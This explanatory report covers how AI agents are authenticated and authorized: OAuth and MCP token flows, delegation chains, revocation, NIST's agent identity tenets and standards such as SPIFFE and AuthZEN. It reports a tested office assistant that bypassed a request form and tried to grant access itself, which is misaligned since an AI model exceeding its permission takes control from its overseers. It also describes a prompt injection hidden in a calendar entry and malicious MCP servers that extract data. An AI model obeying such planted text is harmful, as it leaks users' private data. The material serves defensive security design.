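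*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) addresses the split that Breeze illustrates. It proposes a profile of the agent as a company has deployed it, with minimum standards that the agent must meet however good its average is. The profile is no longer valid once something material changes. If the furniture shop switched off approval, that would presumably be such a change, and the shop would have to assess the agent again.

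A form can also contain false information even when its source is authentic. The Agent2Agent protocol, which six of the 30 products support, already has machine-readable agent cards that let one agent find another and see what it offers, and publishers can sign these cards. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) points out that the signature helps a reader verify who published the card and that nobody has altered it, but does not establish that the description is true or safe to act on.

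## OAuth and the Model Context Protocol: giving an agent part of a user's access

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which most products in the AI Agent Index support, bases its login rules on OAuth. Websites have used OAuth for more than a decade to give one program limited access to a user's account with another. It works well when one program acts for one user, but less well when agents pass work to each other. It also cannot detect that an agent has stopped doing what its user wanted.

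### Consent in exchange for a limited token

Suppose Ruth wants an AI assistant to check her work calendar and book a meeting room. If she gives it her password, it can also read her mail and change her account settings. OAuth lets her grant access to the calendar alone and keep the password to herself.

Four parties take part. Ruth is the resource owner, the person entitled to grant access. The assistant's software is the client. The calendar service is the resource server, which holds the data and answers requests for it. The authorization server checks who Ruth is, asks for her consent and issues the token. One company often runs both servers, but they can belong to different organisations.

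The client opens Ruth's browser at the authorization server and requests certain scopes, such as "calendar:read" and "rooms:book". Ruth logs in there, so the assistant never receives her password, and a consent page shows her which client is requesting access and the scopes it requested. If she agrees, the authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a short-lived code. The client exchanges the code for an access token over a direct connection, which keeps the token out of the browser's history. It then attaches the token to each request, and the calendar service checks it before responding. The authorization server may also issue a refresh token, so the client doesn't have to ask Ruth again when the access token expires.

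Ruth can later withdraw the agent's access without changing her password. But the consent page lists only kinds of action, and an agent may use the "calendar:read" permission for steps that neither Ruth nor the developer foresaw.

### How an MCP client gets its token

MCP connects an agent's software, the MCP client, to tools and data behind an MCP server, which acts as OAuth's resource server. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), in its version of 28 July 2026, sets out the authorization procedure. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes this version as tightening security by turning lessons from earlier failures into requirements.

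The procedure starts with discovery. The client sends a request without a token, and the MCP server rejects it with an error that gives the address of a description file and, ideally, the scopes the request needs. The file lists the authorization server that issues tokens for the MCP server. The client then fetches the authorization server's description, which lists its login addresses and features. An assistant can therefore connect to a room-booking service that its developer did not know about.

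The authorization server must also identify the client making each request. Developers used to register each client with each service by hand, which is impractical when clients and servers have no previous relationship. For these cases, the Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) recommends Client ID Metadata Documents. The client's identifier is a web address where its developer hosts a file listing the client's name and the addresses where it may receive authorization codes. The authorization server fetches the file, checks that the identifier inside matches the web address exactly, and shows the client's name on the consent page. An older method, in which clients registered themselves automatically, remains only for compatibility.

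In a Model Context Protocol proposal for the change, trust comes from the client's domain. That helps if Ruth's employer accepts clients only from domains it knows, but it helps less with an open server, since anyone can buy a domain and name a client "Calendar Helper". Programs on a laptop are also easier to impersonate because they usually receive the code at "localhost", an address that means "this computer" and that other programs on the machine can use too. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) says the metadata file alone cannot prevent impersonation at such an address. It requires the authorization server to display the return address and recommends an extra warning, though most users would learn little from the word "localhost". Even a genuine client ID identifies only the software, so a thousand employees running the same assistant may share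 one.

PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) protects the authorization code as it passes through the browser. The client generates a random secret and sends only a hash, a scrambled version of the secret, with the login request. When the client later exchanges the code for a token, it sends the secret itself, and the authorization server checks that it matches the hash. Someone who intercepts the code cannot use it without the secret. MCP clients must refuse to continue if the authorization server does not advertise support for PKCE.

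Clients must also check which authorization server sent the code. Otherwise, an attacker who runs one server could trick a client into handing over a code that an honest server issued. The client records which server it chose and compares that record with the issuer's name in the reply. The Model Context Protocol currently only recommends that authorization servers include the name, but a future version is expected to require it. If a server neither advertises that it includes the name nor sends it, the client proceeds without the check.

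Audience restriction limits the token to one server. The client must state which MCP server it wants to use, both when it asks for consent and when it collects the token. The MCP server must reject any token issued for another service. It also must not pass on a token it has received, so if it needs to call another service, it must obtain a separate token. If Ruth's assistant also connects to a malicious recipe server, that server cannot use the token it receives to read her calendar.

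An agent often discovers partway through a task that it needs more access. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, explains that tasks can run for a long time and require further privileges as new information appears. If Ruth's assistant holds only "calendar:read" and tries to book a room, the server rejects the request and identifies the missing scope. The client then requests a new token covering both the old scopes and the new one. Keeping the old scopes avoids repeated consent pages, but the token tends to accumulate permissions during a long task. Under least privilege, the assistant would give up "calendar:read" once it has found a free hour.

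### When the user is not there

An agent that releases unused meeting rooms every night has no user present to log in. For such cases, the Model Context Protocol's *OAuth Client Credentials* describes an extension that lets the client obtain a token on its own behalf. The client proves its identity with a stored secret or, preferably, a short-lived statement signed with a private key. The token represents only the agent, so the organisation has to decide beforehand what the agent may do.

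MCP's original specification mentioned the OAuth client credentials flow, but later versions dropped it. *Support OAuth client credentials flow in authorization* (McAdams, 2025) proposed restoring it. Adoption seems slight. According to Zuplo, which sells API management software, the extension for this flow is still a draft, and the official support list shows no client that implements it. Zuplo also says the documentation for ChatGPT and Claude rules out client credentials grants. For now, the extension mainly suits companies that write their own agents.

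Sometimes the agent acts for Ruth but needs her consent while she is away from her browser. In October 2025 the OpenID Foundation published *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025), a paper on authentication and authorization for agents. Otsuka and colleagues credit the Foundation with recognising that impersonation destroys accountability, but object to its proposals' reliance on CIBA (Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication). Under CIBA, the authorization server contacts the user separately, for instance on a phone, while the client waits. Ruth could approve one room booking this way, but an agent that needs approval every few seconds would bring back the prompt fatigue that NIST warns about.

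### What MCP leaves open

Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol, although the procedure it specifies has compulsory steps. Servers reached over the web should follow that procedure if they use authorization. A server running on the user's own machine should not follow it, and takes credentials from its environment instead. These credentials are often an API key in a settings file, the arrangement that exposed OpenClaw's users.

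*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic of about 2,000 MCP servers, none of which had authentication. The scan predates the current version of MCP, and many of those servers may have been experiments. But the rule is optional, so it gives their operators no reason to add authentication.

Some of the required steps also depend on unfinished documents. MCP requires authorization servers to implement OAuth 2.1, which is still an IETF draft. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026) is also a draft. Its version 02 was published on 6 July 2026 and expires on 7 January 2027. MCP's July version refers to version 00 of that draft, and MCP's working draft already refers to version 03.

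MCP also does not cover the workings of the authorization server. It recommends short-lived access tokens but sets no maximum lifetime. It does not require a token to identify the agent as well as the user, so a company could meet every requirement and still have logs that show only Ruth.

The procedure can establish which server issued a token, but not whether that server is trustworthy. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) reports that organisations mostly decide this using unsigned descriptions and hand-made lists of approved parties. It recommends signed descriptions that can be traced to an authority both sides already trust. Such an authority could vouch for a tool's operator, but the tool might still behave badly.

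Agent2Agent (A2A), the protocol agents use to find and instruct each other, leaves even more to other protocols. According to Otsuka and colleagues, it defers all decisions about identity and authorization to them and has gaps in how it handles token lifetimes, scopes and consent. An agent's card can thus show a caller what the agent offers without establishing on whose authority the caller is acting. Prakash notes that publishers themselves declare the identity on their agents' cards.

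### One token and what it proves

Suppose the company's login server supports delegation and issues the following token to Ruth's assistant. The labels are shortened. In a real MCP token, for example, the audience would be the calendar server's full web address.

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "ruth",
  "act": { "sub": "assistant-4" },
  "aud": "calendar-service",
  "scope": "calendar:read rooms:book",
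  "iat": 1796115600,
  "exp": 1796116200
}
```

This is the content of a JSON Web Token, a common format. The issuer signs the token so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. Ruth is the subject ("sub") and the assistant is the actor ("act"), the arrangement that the Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) recommends for agents working on a person's behalf. The login server issued the token at 09:00 UTC on 1 December 2026, and it expires at 09:10. The two long numbers give these times in seconds since the start of 1970.

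At 09:04 the assistant asks to book Room 5 for an hour on Thursday. The calendar service checks the token's signature against the login server's public key, then checks its audience, expiry time and scope.

| Field | What the calendar service can conclude | What it cannot conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer and signature | The login server issued this token and nobody has changed it | That the login server gave it to the right party |
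| Subject | The access comes from Ruth's account | That Ruth knows about this request |
| Actor | The login server accepted the client as assistant-4 | That assistant-4 is the party now using the token, or which instructions it is following |
| Audience | The token is meant for the calendar service | Where the assistant will send what it reads |
| Scope | The token covers reading calendars and booking rooms | Which room Ruth wanted, or how many |
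| Expiry | The token has not run out | That Ruth still consents |

The booking goes through. A request to book every room until Christmas would also go through, unless the calendar service has its own rule against it. The scope doesn't determine whose calendars the assistant may read, so the service has to check Ruth's own permissions. If it doesn't, the assistant becomes a confused deputy, as in the earlier examples.

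### Three agents in a chain

Now suppose assistant-4 asks meeting-agent-2 to organise the meeting, and meeting-agent-2 asks room-agent-7 to book the room. The quickest method is to pass Ruth's token down the chain. Since it is a bearer token, it works for room-agent-7, and the calendar service records assistant-4 as the party that booked the room.

Token exchange, which Jones and colleagues specified in the IETF document RFC 8693, avoids this false record. Each agent trades the token it received for a new one, in which the earlier actors can appear nested inside the current one:

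```json
{
  "sub": "ruth",
  "act": {
    "sub": "room-agent-7",
    "act": {
      "sub": "meeting-agent-2",
      "act": { "sub": "assistant-4" }
    }
  }
}
```

Token exchange has room to record the entire chain of agents, so Prakash's claim that it leaves no record of the original chain is too strong. But the record is optional, and it is the login server's statement about the agents, which none of them signs. The nested names are also only for information, so the calendar service is not allowed to refuse the booking because it distrusts meeting-agent-2. If the agents belong to different companies, each company's login server has to trust the one before it and copy the names across. The OpenID Foundation warns that the service at the end of such a chain may see only the last agent.

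Scopes need not narrow at each step either. To book a room, room-agent-7 needs "rooms:book" but not "calendar:read". Under token exchange, the login server decides what the new token covers, and it may copy both scopes. A paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, a group of technology companies, recommends that scopes narrow at each step and forbids them to exceed the rights of the person who delegated. The advice is voluntary, and the calendar service cannot tell from the last token whether anyone followed it.

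Revocation causes the most practical trouble. Suppose Ruth withdraws her consent at 09:03. The login server stops issuing tokens, but room-agent-7 already has one. Jones and colleagues treat each exchange as a one-time event, so cancelling the first token does not necessarily cancel those derived from it. The calendar service checks the token's signature without contacting the login server, so it accepts the booking until the last token expires. A few minutes' delay is tolerable here. But members of the OpenID Foundation's working group have seen companies store four-month tokens for agents to use, and such a token would still let room-agent-7 book rooms in March.

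The Coalition for Secure AI recommends tokens that last seconds to minutes and a central service that cancels every later delegation when someone revokes an earlier one. It also advises organisations to cap the number of handovers in chains they control and, when they rely on outside agents, at least to limit the scopes and lifetimes of the access they delegate. But cancelling every later delegation can remove access an agent still needs, since meeting-agent-2 may also be working for Ruth's colleagues. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a research survey, describes a design called VERA that lets a shared agent keep its access as long as at least one independent chain of authorization remains valid.

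### Proposed repairs

Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) protects against the use of stolen tokens. The client creates a public and a private key, and the authorization server writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With each request, the client uses the private key to sign a short statement that includes the address it is calling and the time. The calendar service checks the signature against the fingerprint, so a thief who copies the token from a log cannot use it without the private key. If assistant-4 passed on its token, room-agent-7 could not use it either. The IETF published DPoP as a standard in 2023, but MCP's core rules still prescribe plain bearer tokens. DPoP also does not help if an attacker controls the agent, because the agent will sign whatever it sends.

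Rich Authorization Requests, another IETF standard from 2023, address the vagueness of scopes. Ruth's token could contain a structured entry for one booking instead of "rooms:book", with Room 5, Thursday and a limit of 60 minutes as separate fields. The calendar service could then refuse a request for all the rooms until Christmas. This resembles the "flight plans" in NIST's blog post and has the same weakness, because the assistant must know what it needs before it asks. Each service also has to define its own fields and explain them on a consent page. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends the method for agents, but it is not among the standards that MCP's July version is based on.

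Transaction Tokens are for requests that pass through many services within one organisation. The first service swaps the incoming access token for a short-lived signed record of the transaction, and the services behind it pass that record along. Those services can then see who started the request without receiving the access token. Prakash describes an IETF draft that adapts the idea to agents by adding fields for the agent and its principal. He says the draft does not cover chains that cross into another organisation and has no rules for narrowing scopes.

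The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant moves the decision about access from the user to their employer. AI Beat (2026), a small news site, gives the example of 500 engineers who each connect an agent to twelve MCP servers, creating 6,000 separate consents that the IT department cannot see or cancel together. With this grant, Ruth logs in to her company's identity provider once. If company policy allows her to use the calendar server, the identity provider gives her client a signed statement for the calendar's authorization server, which accepts it and issues an ordinary access token without showing Ruth a further consent page.

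The method is an IETF working-group draft, and MCP has adopted it as an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization. In *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, Carleton (2026) declared the extension stable on 18 June 2026 and reported that Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta were adopting it. According to the Model Context Protocol, the extension is never on by default, and a client must explicitly support it. The OpenID Foundation's *Gartner IAM Summit MCP Security Interop* (2026) includes it in a planned test of whether different companies' products work together.

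This is probably the most useful of the fixes for workplaces, because it uses the identity provider that already manages a company's logins. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, security teams can add or remove access to MCP servers from one place, including when an employee leaves. But an overly generous policy applies to everybody at once, and Ruth may not notice what her agent can reach. The approach also doesn't help a parent who wants an agent to read a school's website, because the parent has no such identity provider.

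AIP, Prakash's own design, replaces the login server's record of the chain with signatures from the agents. Ruth or her company signs a first block that states the allowed actions, a budget, an expiry time and the maximum number of handovers. Each agent that passes work on adds a signed block with the next agent's name, the purpose and a set of permissions. An agent can narrow the permissions without contacting any server, and any block that widens them fails verification. The last agent may add a block recording the result and its cost. The calendar service can then check the whole chain from the token alone.

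AIP adds too little delay to be an obstacle. Prakash built versions in Rust and Python, which check the simple one-step form in 0.049 and 0.189 milliseconds respectively. In the form for longer chains, each handover adds 340 to 380 bytes, and checking a chain of five still takes less than a millisecond. In a test with several agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time, most of which was presumably spent running the model.

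The security results are harder to judge because Prakash designed both the protocol and the attacks. AIP rejected all 600 attacks he tried, across six categories. In two categories, chains with too many handovers and attempts to evade the audit record, only the form for longer chains caught the attacks. Prakash also chose the seven criteria for a comparison in which only AIP meets them all. AIP is one researcher's proposal, and Ruth could not use it until agent developers and the services their agents call supported it.

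### A valid token in a misled agent

Suppose an appointment in Ruth's calendar comes from outside the company and contains hidden instructions for any AI that reads it to copy the month's appointments into the description of the next room booking and invite an outside address. Ruth's assistant reads the calendar, follows the instructions and books Room 5. Both actions are within its scopes, "calendar:read" and "rooms:book". The token's signature, audience and expiry time are valid, and the actor field correctly names assistant-4. DPoP would confirm that the right client sent the request. A Rich Authorization Request could limit the room and the hour, but Ruth's appointments would still reach the attacker unless it also restricted the description and the guests.

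Zhou and Zhang point out that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it to someone else, though a single login can easily grant both. Text that an agent retrieves may legitimately influence its decisions, for example by supplying a colleague's address, but it gains no authority by entering the agent's input. They find that MCP and A2A standardise coarse scopes and authentication between endpoints, but leave finer restrictions to other mechanisms.

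ToolFence, one of the research systems they describe, checks where the sensitive values in a tool call came from. It could block the booking if a rule forbids including calendar text in a message to an outsider. Other systems label data and track the labels through the task. All of these systems depend on accurate labels and on rules that somebody has to write. The same kind of transfer would have been legitimate if Ruth had asked the assistant to send a client her free hours.

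Otsuka and colleagues are more pessimistic. They judge authentication to be the most mature part of agent identity, while authorization is partly solved for simple cases and unsolved for long chains. They think more engineering alone will not close the remaining gaps, because no current technology can verify an agent's intentions. They may be right about intentions, but checks on particular actions and data can still prevent much of the harm. For example, the calendar service can refuse an outside guest on a booking full of private appointments, whatever the agent intended.

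An MCP server can also be malicious. It supplies descriptions of its tools, which the model reads as text. The OpenID Foundation describes demonstrations in which a server offering a "random fact of the day" seemed harmless at first, then changed its behaviour to extract data or manipulate other tools. Researchers at Invariant Labs used such methods to obtain login keys and configuration files from two widely used AI programs, Claude Desktop and Cursor. MCP's authorization rules help a server decide whether to accept a client, but a client that follows them correctly may still be connected to a hostile server.

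Zhou and Zhang recommend testing what an agent could have done without authorization as well as what it did. If Ruth's assistant books Room 5 and does nothing else, the log shows nothing wrong, even though the assistant could also have copied her calendar until 09:10.

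## NIST's agent identity project: giving an agent an identity of its own

An OAuth token can name an agent as well as its user, but only if the login server has a reliable name for the agent and a way to check that the right program is using it. NIST has spent much of 2026 working out how organisations should provide both. It has consulted industry and published ten design principles, and a practical guide is due to follow.

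### From a request for information to ten tenets

The work began in January, when NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) issued a broad request for information about the security of AI agents. CAISI, which has since become CAISSI, deals with AI companies on the government's behalf. *NIST Requesting Industry Input on Security Risks, Safeguards for Agentic AI* (Collins, 2026) lists the request's topics as threats, technical controls, assessment methods, safeguards in deployment and research priorities. Replies were due by 9 March.

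On 5 February another part of NIST, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), released the concept paper by Booth and colleagues. The NCCoE teams up with companies to build working examples of security methods, and the paper proposed such a project on agent identity. Booth and colleagues asked what information an agent's identity must contain, whether the identity should last longer than a single task, and what counts as strong authentication for an agent. They asked how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action, how to keep logs that nobody can falsify, and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection. They also asked how agents differ from microservices, the small cooperating programs behind many online services. If the differences are small, companies can reuse much of what they already have.

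CAISI announced the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February. Executive Gov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* lists its three priorities as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The first priority includes American leadership in international standards bodies, and NIST presented the initiative as a way to strengthen US dominance in AI, so it has a commercial purpose as well as a security one.

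Galluzzo told the conference covered by Biometric Update that the concept paper drew around 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments. NIST used the responses in its August blog post about poor credential practices and has since published a summary of them. In September, the NCCoE outlined a demonstration in DevSecOps, the practice of building security checks into software development and release, according to FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*. Software development is a sensible place to start because a company usually controls the agent, the code it changes and the servers it runs on, so it can test an identity system without outsiders having to adopt it.

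The ten design tenets followed on 27 October. The project's final product will be a practice guide in NIST's SP 1800 series, with example systems, build details and lessons from laboratory work on commercially available products. NIST invites comments on a rolling basis on the project's web page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

None of these documents is binding by itself, but Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* predicts that companies' security reviews will ask for similar controls by the end of 2026. Many organisations would struggle to pass such reviews. In a Kiteworks survey cited by Zuplo, 63% of organisations could not restrict agents to their intended purposes, and 60% could not quickly stop a misbehaving agent. Kiteworks is a security vendor that sells products for these problems, so its figures need independent confirmation.

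### What the tenets ask for

Booth (2026) wrote *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* with Fisher and Galluzzo of NIST and Tom Clancy of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government. The tenets apply to both companies and consumers. The table gives Biometric Update's summary of their main requirements and adds examples from Ruth's expense agent.

| Demand | What it could mean for the expense agent |
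|---|---|
| An identity of its own | The log names expense-agent-4 as well as Ruth |
| A link to whoever launched it | The company can find the person or team that started the agent |
| Delegation | The agent submits the report with authority from Ruth |
| Least privilege | It can submit a report but not approve one |
| Temporary, revocable access | Its permission ends with the task, or earlier if the company withdraws it |
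| People involved when the stakes rise | A manager must confirm a claim of €5,000 but not one of €12 |
| Policy kept apart from the agent's choices | The spending limit is in a system the agent cannot edit |
| Deterministic access decisions | The same claim gets the same answer however the agent words it |
| A tamper-evident record | The agent cannot alter the log, and changes by anyone else leave a trace |

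Organisations are meant to apply the tenets according to risk, based on the agent's transactions, its environment, and the data and tools it can use. An agent that looks up train times needs less supervision than one that pays suppliers. But each organisation judges the risk itself, and a company in a hurry has a reason to call its agent low-risk.

NIST admits that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. Delegation is probably one of the gaps. WorkOS, which sells login software, notes that NIST treats chains in which one agent calls a second, which calls a third, as an open question. Revocation along such a chain is probably another gap.

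Whether an agent's requests should also carry a person's name depends on the agent's work. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, compares two agents. One sorts support tickets from all customers and works for no particular employee, so it should act under its own name alone. The other changes servers for an engineer, so each request should also carry the engineer's name, and the agent should be able to do only what both it and the engineer are allowed to do. Thakker would also let the second agent propose changes but not apply them, and its proposals would go through the same review as a person's.

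### How the tenets combine against a confused deputy

NIST wants to combine delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic decisions to guard against a confused deputy. A practitioner's article in Biometric Update, *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, describes an incident that helps show why. During a test of an office assistant that could file requests for access, a tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and that the deadline was the next day. The agent skipped the request form and tried to grant the access itself, although nobody had attacked it or told it to do that.

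The article then describes a hypothetical employee, Emily, asking the assistant for permission to view the Acme usage dashboard. If the assistant uses a shared administrator account, it can grant her request immediately. It could also grant access to anyone who persuades it, or to someone who hides instructions in a document it reads. The log would record only that an administrator account had changed a permission.

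With delegation, the assistant acts under its own name on Emily's behalf, and the system checks both her rights and the assistant's. So a colleague who isn't allowed to see Acme's data cannot get it by asking an assistant with broader access. But delegation alone would still let a manipulated agent do anything that both it and Emily are allowed to do, including deleting Emily's files.

Least privilege closes most of that gap. Before the assistant acts, the system shows Emily exactly what the assistant will submit. Once she confirms, the system records the assistant, her account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, submitting a single request for viewing access. If the assistant tries to grant the access directly, the attempt now fails.

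The rule for who may request access to Acme's dashboard must also be kept where the agent cannot change it. If the rule were only a line in the agent's instructions, a persuasive document might lead the model to disregard it. A second model that checks each request, like OpenClaw's Auto Review, could be misled too. In the article's design, ordinary software compares the submission with the record and accepts only one matching submission. If the reply is lost and the agent tries again, it receives the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. Asking for another dashboard requires a new confirmation from Emily.

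These protections depend on Emily herself having confirmed. If the agent can click "approve" itself, the record is worthless, so for riskier requests the article recommends a step the agent cannot perform, such as a biometric check. A proxy that adds credentials to an agent's requests can also undo the protections. Companies use such proxies so that the agent never sees the credentials, but Thakker warns that a proxy that adds them to every request is itself a confused deputy. It needs its own list of permitted destinations and has to distinguish between the agents using it.

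### How SPIFFE and WIMSE identify a program

All of this assumes that a system can tell one agent from another. Each agent could be given a secret to identify itself, but it would have to keep that secret somewhere. Storing it in a vault only postpones the problem, because the agent needs another secret to open the vault.

The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) is an open standard that avoids the need for that first secret. It uses attestation, in which the computer supplies evidence about the program running on it. Suppose Ruth's company uses SPIRE, a widely used implementation of SPIFFE. An administrator registers the name "expense-agent" and specifies which program may use it, such as one that runs from an approved software package under a particular system account.

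SPIRE first checks the machine, for example with a statement signed by the cloud provider or a security chip inside the computer. When the agent's software starts, it requests an identity from a SPIRE helper on the same machine. The helper uses the operating system to identify the process that made the request, then compares that process's package and account with the registered ones. If they match, the software receives a certificate with its name and a private key to prove that the certificate belongs to it. The certificate lasts an hour by default and SPIRE renews it automatically, so nobody has to put a long-lived password in a settings file.

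The expense agent can then use the certificate to identify itself to the company's login server, which issues a token naming both the agent and Ruth. The token is still needed because the certificate does not show who the agent is working for. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* points out that an agent may act for several principals within a single task.

SPIRE's checks would not detect that a doctored invoice had misled the agent. Copies of the agent usually share a name unless the administrator registers them separately. The checks are even less reliable on a private laptop, because the owner can alter both the program and the operating system that supplies information about it.

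SPIFFE works best inside one organisation. Two companies can link their systems by exchanging the public keys that verify each other's certificates. But a request from Ruth's agent to an airline may pass through gateways that end one encrypted connection and start another. The airline's booking program then receives the last gateway's certificate instead of the agent's.

An IETF working group called Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE) is developing common rules for such cases. The agent sends its request with a signed token that contains its name and public key, and uses the matching private key to prove that the token is its own. The token and the proof can pass through the gateways, so the booking program can check them itself. WIMSE also covers how to pass information about the original request from one program to the next. Even with a common format, the airline still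 has to decide whether it trusts Ruth's company to name its agents honestly.

### How SCIM creates and removes accounts

An agent also needs accounts in the systems it uses, and somebody has to close them. The System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM), which the IETF published as a standard in 2015, automates creating and closing accounts for employees. When Ruth joined the company, its identity provider could send the expense system a message to create an account for her. When she leaves, another message disables or deletes the account.

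The same SCIM messages could create an account for an agent at the start of a project and remove it at the end. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that Kantara, an industry association for digital identity, warns of identities that remain after an agent has gone and of unused credentials that an attacker can exploit. Kantara also warns of "identity drift", in which an agent gains new abilities while its permissions and the trust placed in it stay the same. SCIM can help with abandoned accounts, but it cannot detect changes in an agent's abilities.

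The 2015 standard has records for users and groups but none for agents. A company can register an agent as a user, but reports on staff accounts may then count the agent as an employee. Several individual drafts from 2025 propose a separate type of record for agents. Even with a separate record, an agent's tokens may remain valid after its account is removed.

### Keeping the access decision outside the model

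AuthZEN and Next Generation Access Control (NGAC) both leave the access decision to ordinary software instead of the model.

AuthZEN, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, defines how a service asks a separate policy system for a decision. When the expense agent tries to submit report 881, the expense system could send this question:

```json
{
  "subject": { "type": "user", "id": "ruth" },
  "action": { "name": "submit" },
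  "resource": { "type": "expense_report", "id": "881" },
  "context": { "agent": "expense-agent-4", "amount_eur": 412 }
}
```

The policy system returns a decision of true or false, and the expense system enforces it. The company can therefore keep its rules in one place, even if it buys the two systems from different suppliers. AuthZEN standardises the request and response but leaves the rules to the company.

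NGAC, an American standard that grew out of research at NIST, is one way to write those rules. It represents them as a network of links. One link places Ruth in the group "sales staff", and another places report 881 in the folder "sales expenses". A third allows sales staff to submit items from that folder. For each request, the software checks whether the links connect Ruth to the report with permission for that action. NGAC also has prohibitions, so the company can forbid the expense agent to approve any report, even when it acts for a manager who could approve it. If Ruth moves to another department, the administrator changes one link to end her access through the old group.

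Neither system protects against false information in the question. If the expense system takes the amount from the agent's description, a manipulated agent can describe a claim for €2,412 as one for €412 and get the wrong answer even though the rule is correct. The expense system has to read the amount from the report itself.

Companies have also begun to use AI to write the rules. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* describes a trial in which Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone had AI models read contracts and turn the obligations in them into rules for network access. Vodafone's Steffen Krippner said an agent could do in a day what normally takes an engineer several weeks. The companies first test each rule without enforcing it, require a person to approve high-risk changes, introduce rules gradually, and feed the system contradictory data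 to find errors. Without such checks, a misread clause could become a fixed rule that the policy system applies to every request.

### Whether existing standards are enough

NIST's main argument for extending existing standards is that agents have revived old problems, such as shared passwords and excessive permissions, that already have remedies. A new scheme also couldn't help Ruth until her employer, the agent's developer and every service the agent calls had adopted it.

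Much of industry agrees that the existing frameworks should be extended. This was the most common position in replies to the January request, according to the Technology Policy Institute's summary, *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi and several trade and research groups wanted NIST to add material on agents to documents such as its catalogue of security controls. Some of these companies sell identity services based on current standards and would gain from keeping them, though they may still be right about the cost of replacing them.

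Some of the objections come from people who have tried the same approach. Kantara's risk group originally planned to extend its framework for human identities to agents, but its chair, John Fiske, said the group found the problems different enough to need a separate framework. Agents have no fixed location, may exist for seconds, and can be copied in large numbers. But Kantara's framework is a list of risks, so the group's experience shows that agents pose new risks. It doesn't show that protocols such as OAuth cannot carry an agent's identity.

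The OpenID Foundation, which maintains some of the existing standards, told NIST that the infrastructure for identity and access is "still maturing" in practice and that agent systems need finer detail than it can provide. South and colleagues also find that current frameworks can handle simple uses of agents, but that highly autonomous uses raise unsolved questions about delegated authority and large-scale access control.

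In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues go further and propose giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, and making information about that instance available to whoever deals with it. A shop could check whether the system had a safety certificate. An investigator could find out whom to question after an accident, and anyone could find out whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning agent. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most justified where a system can affect the world substantially, for instance by making payments or contacting people.

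SPIFFE doesn't provide this kind of information. The name "expense-agent" means something inside Ruth's company, but an airline can't learn anything from it about safety tests or who will answer a complaint. The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because a company could use SPIFFE to establish which program is running and attach the information that Chan and colleagues want outsiders to have.

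Other proposals would let an agent carry such information with it. SpruceID, a company that sells digital wallet and verifiable credential software, offers NIST its experience with both in *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026). A verifiable credential is a statement signed by an issuer, which the holder can show to others. An employer could issue one authorizing an agent to buy train tickets, and a ticket seller could check the signature without an account at the employer. The ticket seller would also need a reason to trust the employer's signature, as the airline does under WIMSE.

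A registry could supply that trust, or at least a place to look agents up. According to *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a post from the authorization vendor Permit.io, the US National Security Agency advises organisations to keep a registry of trusted agents and refuse access to any identity or key outside it. This is practical inside one company, but a public registry is harder to set up. Huang, Narajala and colleagues proposed one in 2025 called the Agent Name Service, modelled on the system that turns website names into network addresses. A program would look up an agent's name and receive its address, its certificate and a description of its abilities. Whoever ran the registry would have to settle disputes over names and remove malicious agents, which would give them considerable power over which agents could do business.

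The IETF has made more progress on general tools than on agent-specific ones. Its OAuth working group has adopted Transaction Tokens, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, Client ID Metadata Documents and a way to log in to an OAuth server with a SPIFFE credential. The WIMSE group has adopted its own architecture and credential formats. All of these serve ordinary programs as well as AI agents. Drafts written specifically for agents, including McGuinness's actor profile and the Agent Name Service, began as individual submissions, so anyone who builds on one risks having it change or disappear. An adopted draft's file name begins with "draft-ietf" and the working group's name, while an individual's draft usually has a surname in place of "ietf".

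### The privacy objection to lasting identifiers

An ID that makes an agent accountable can also make its user easy to track. Suppose Ruth's personal agent uses one permanent ID to order medicine, ask a lawyer about divorce and apply for jobs. If the pharmacy, the law firm and the recruiter share data with the same advertising company, that company can link the three activities without knowing Ruth's name. A delivery address from one purchase would then reveal who she is.

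The objection is much weaker for expense-agent-4, which acts for an employer inside the employer's own systems. Ruth's company already records her use of the expense system, so a lasting name for the agent adds little to what the company knows.

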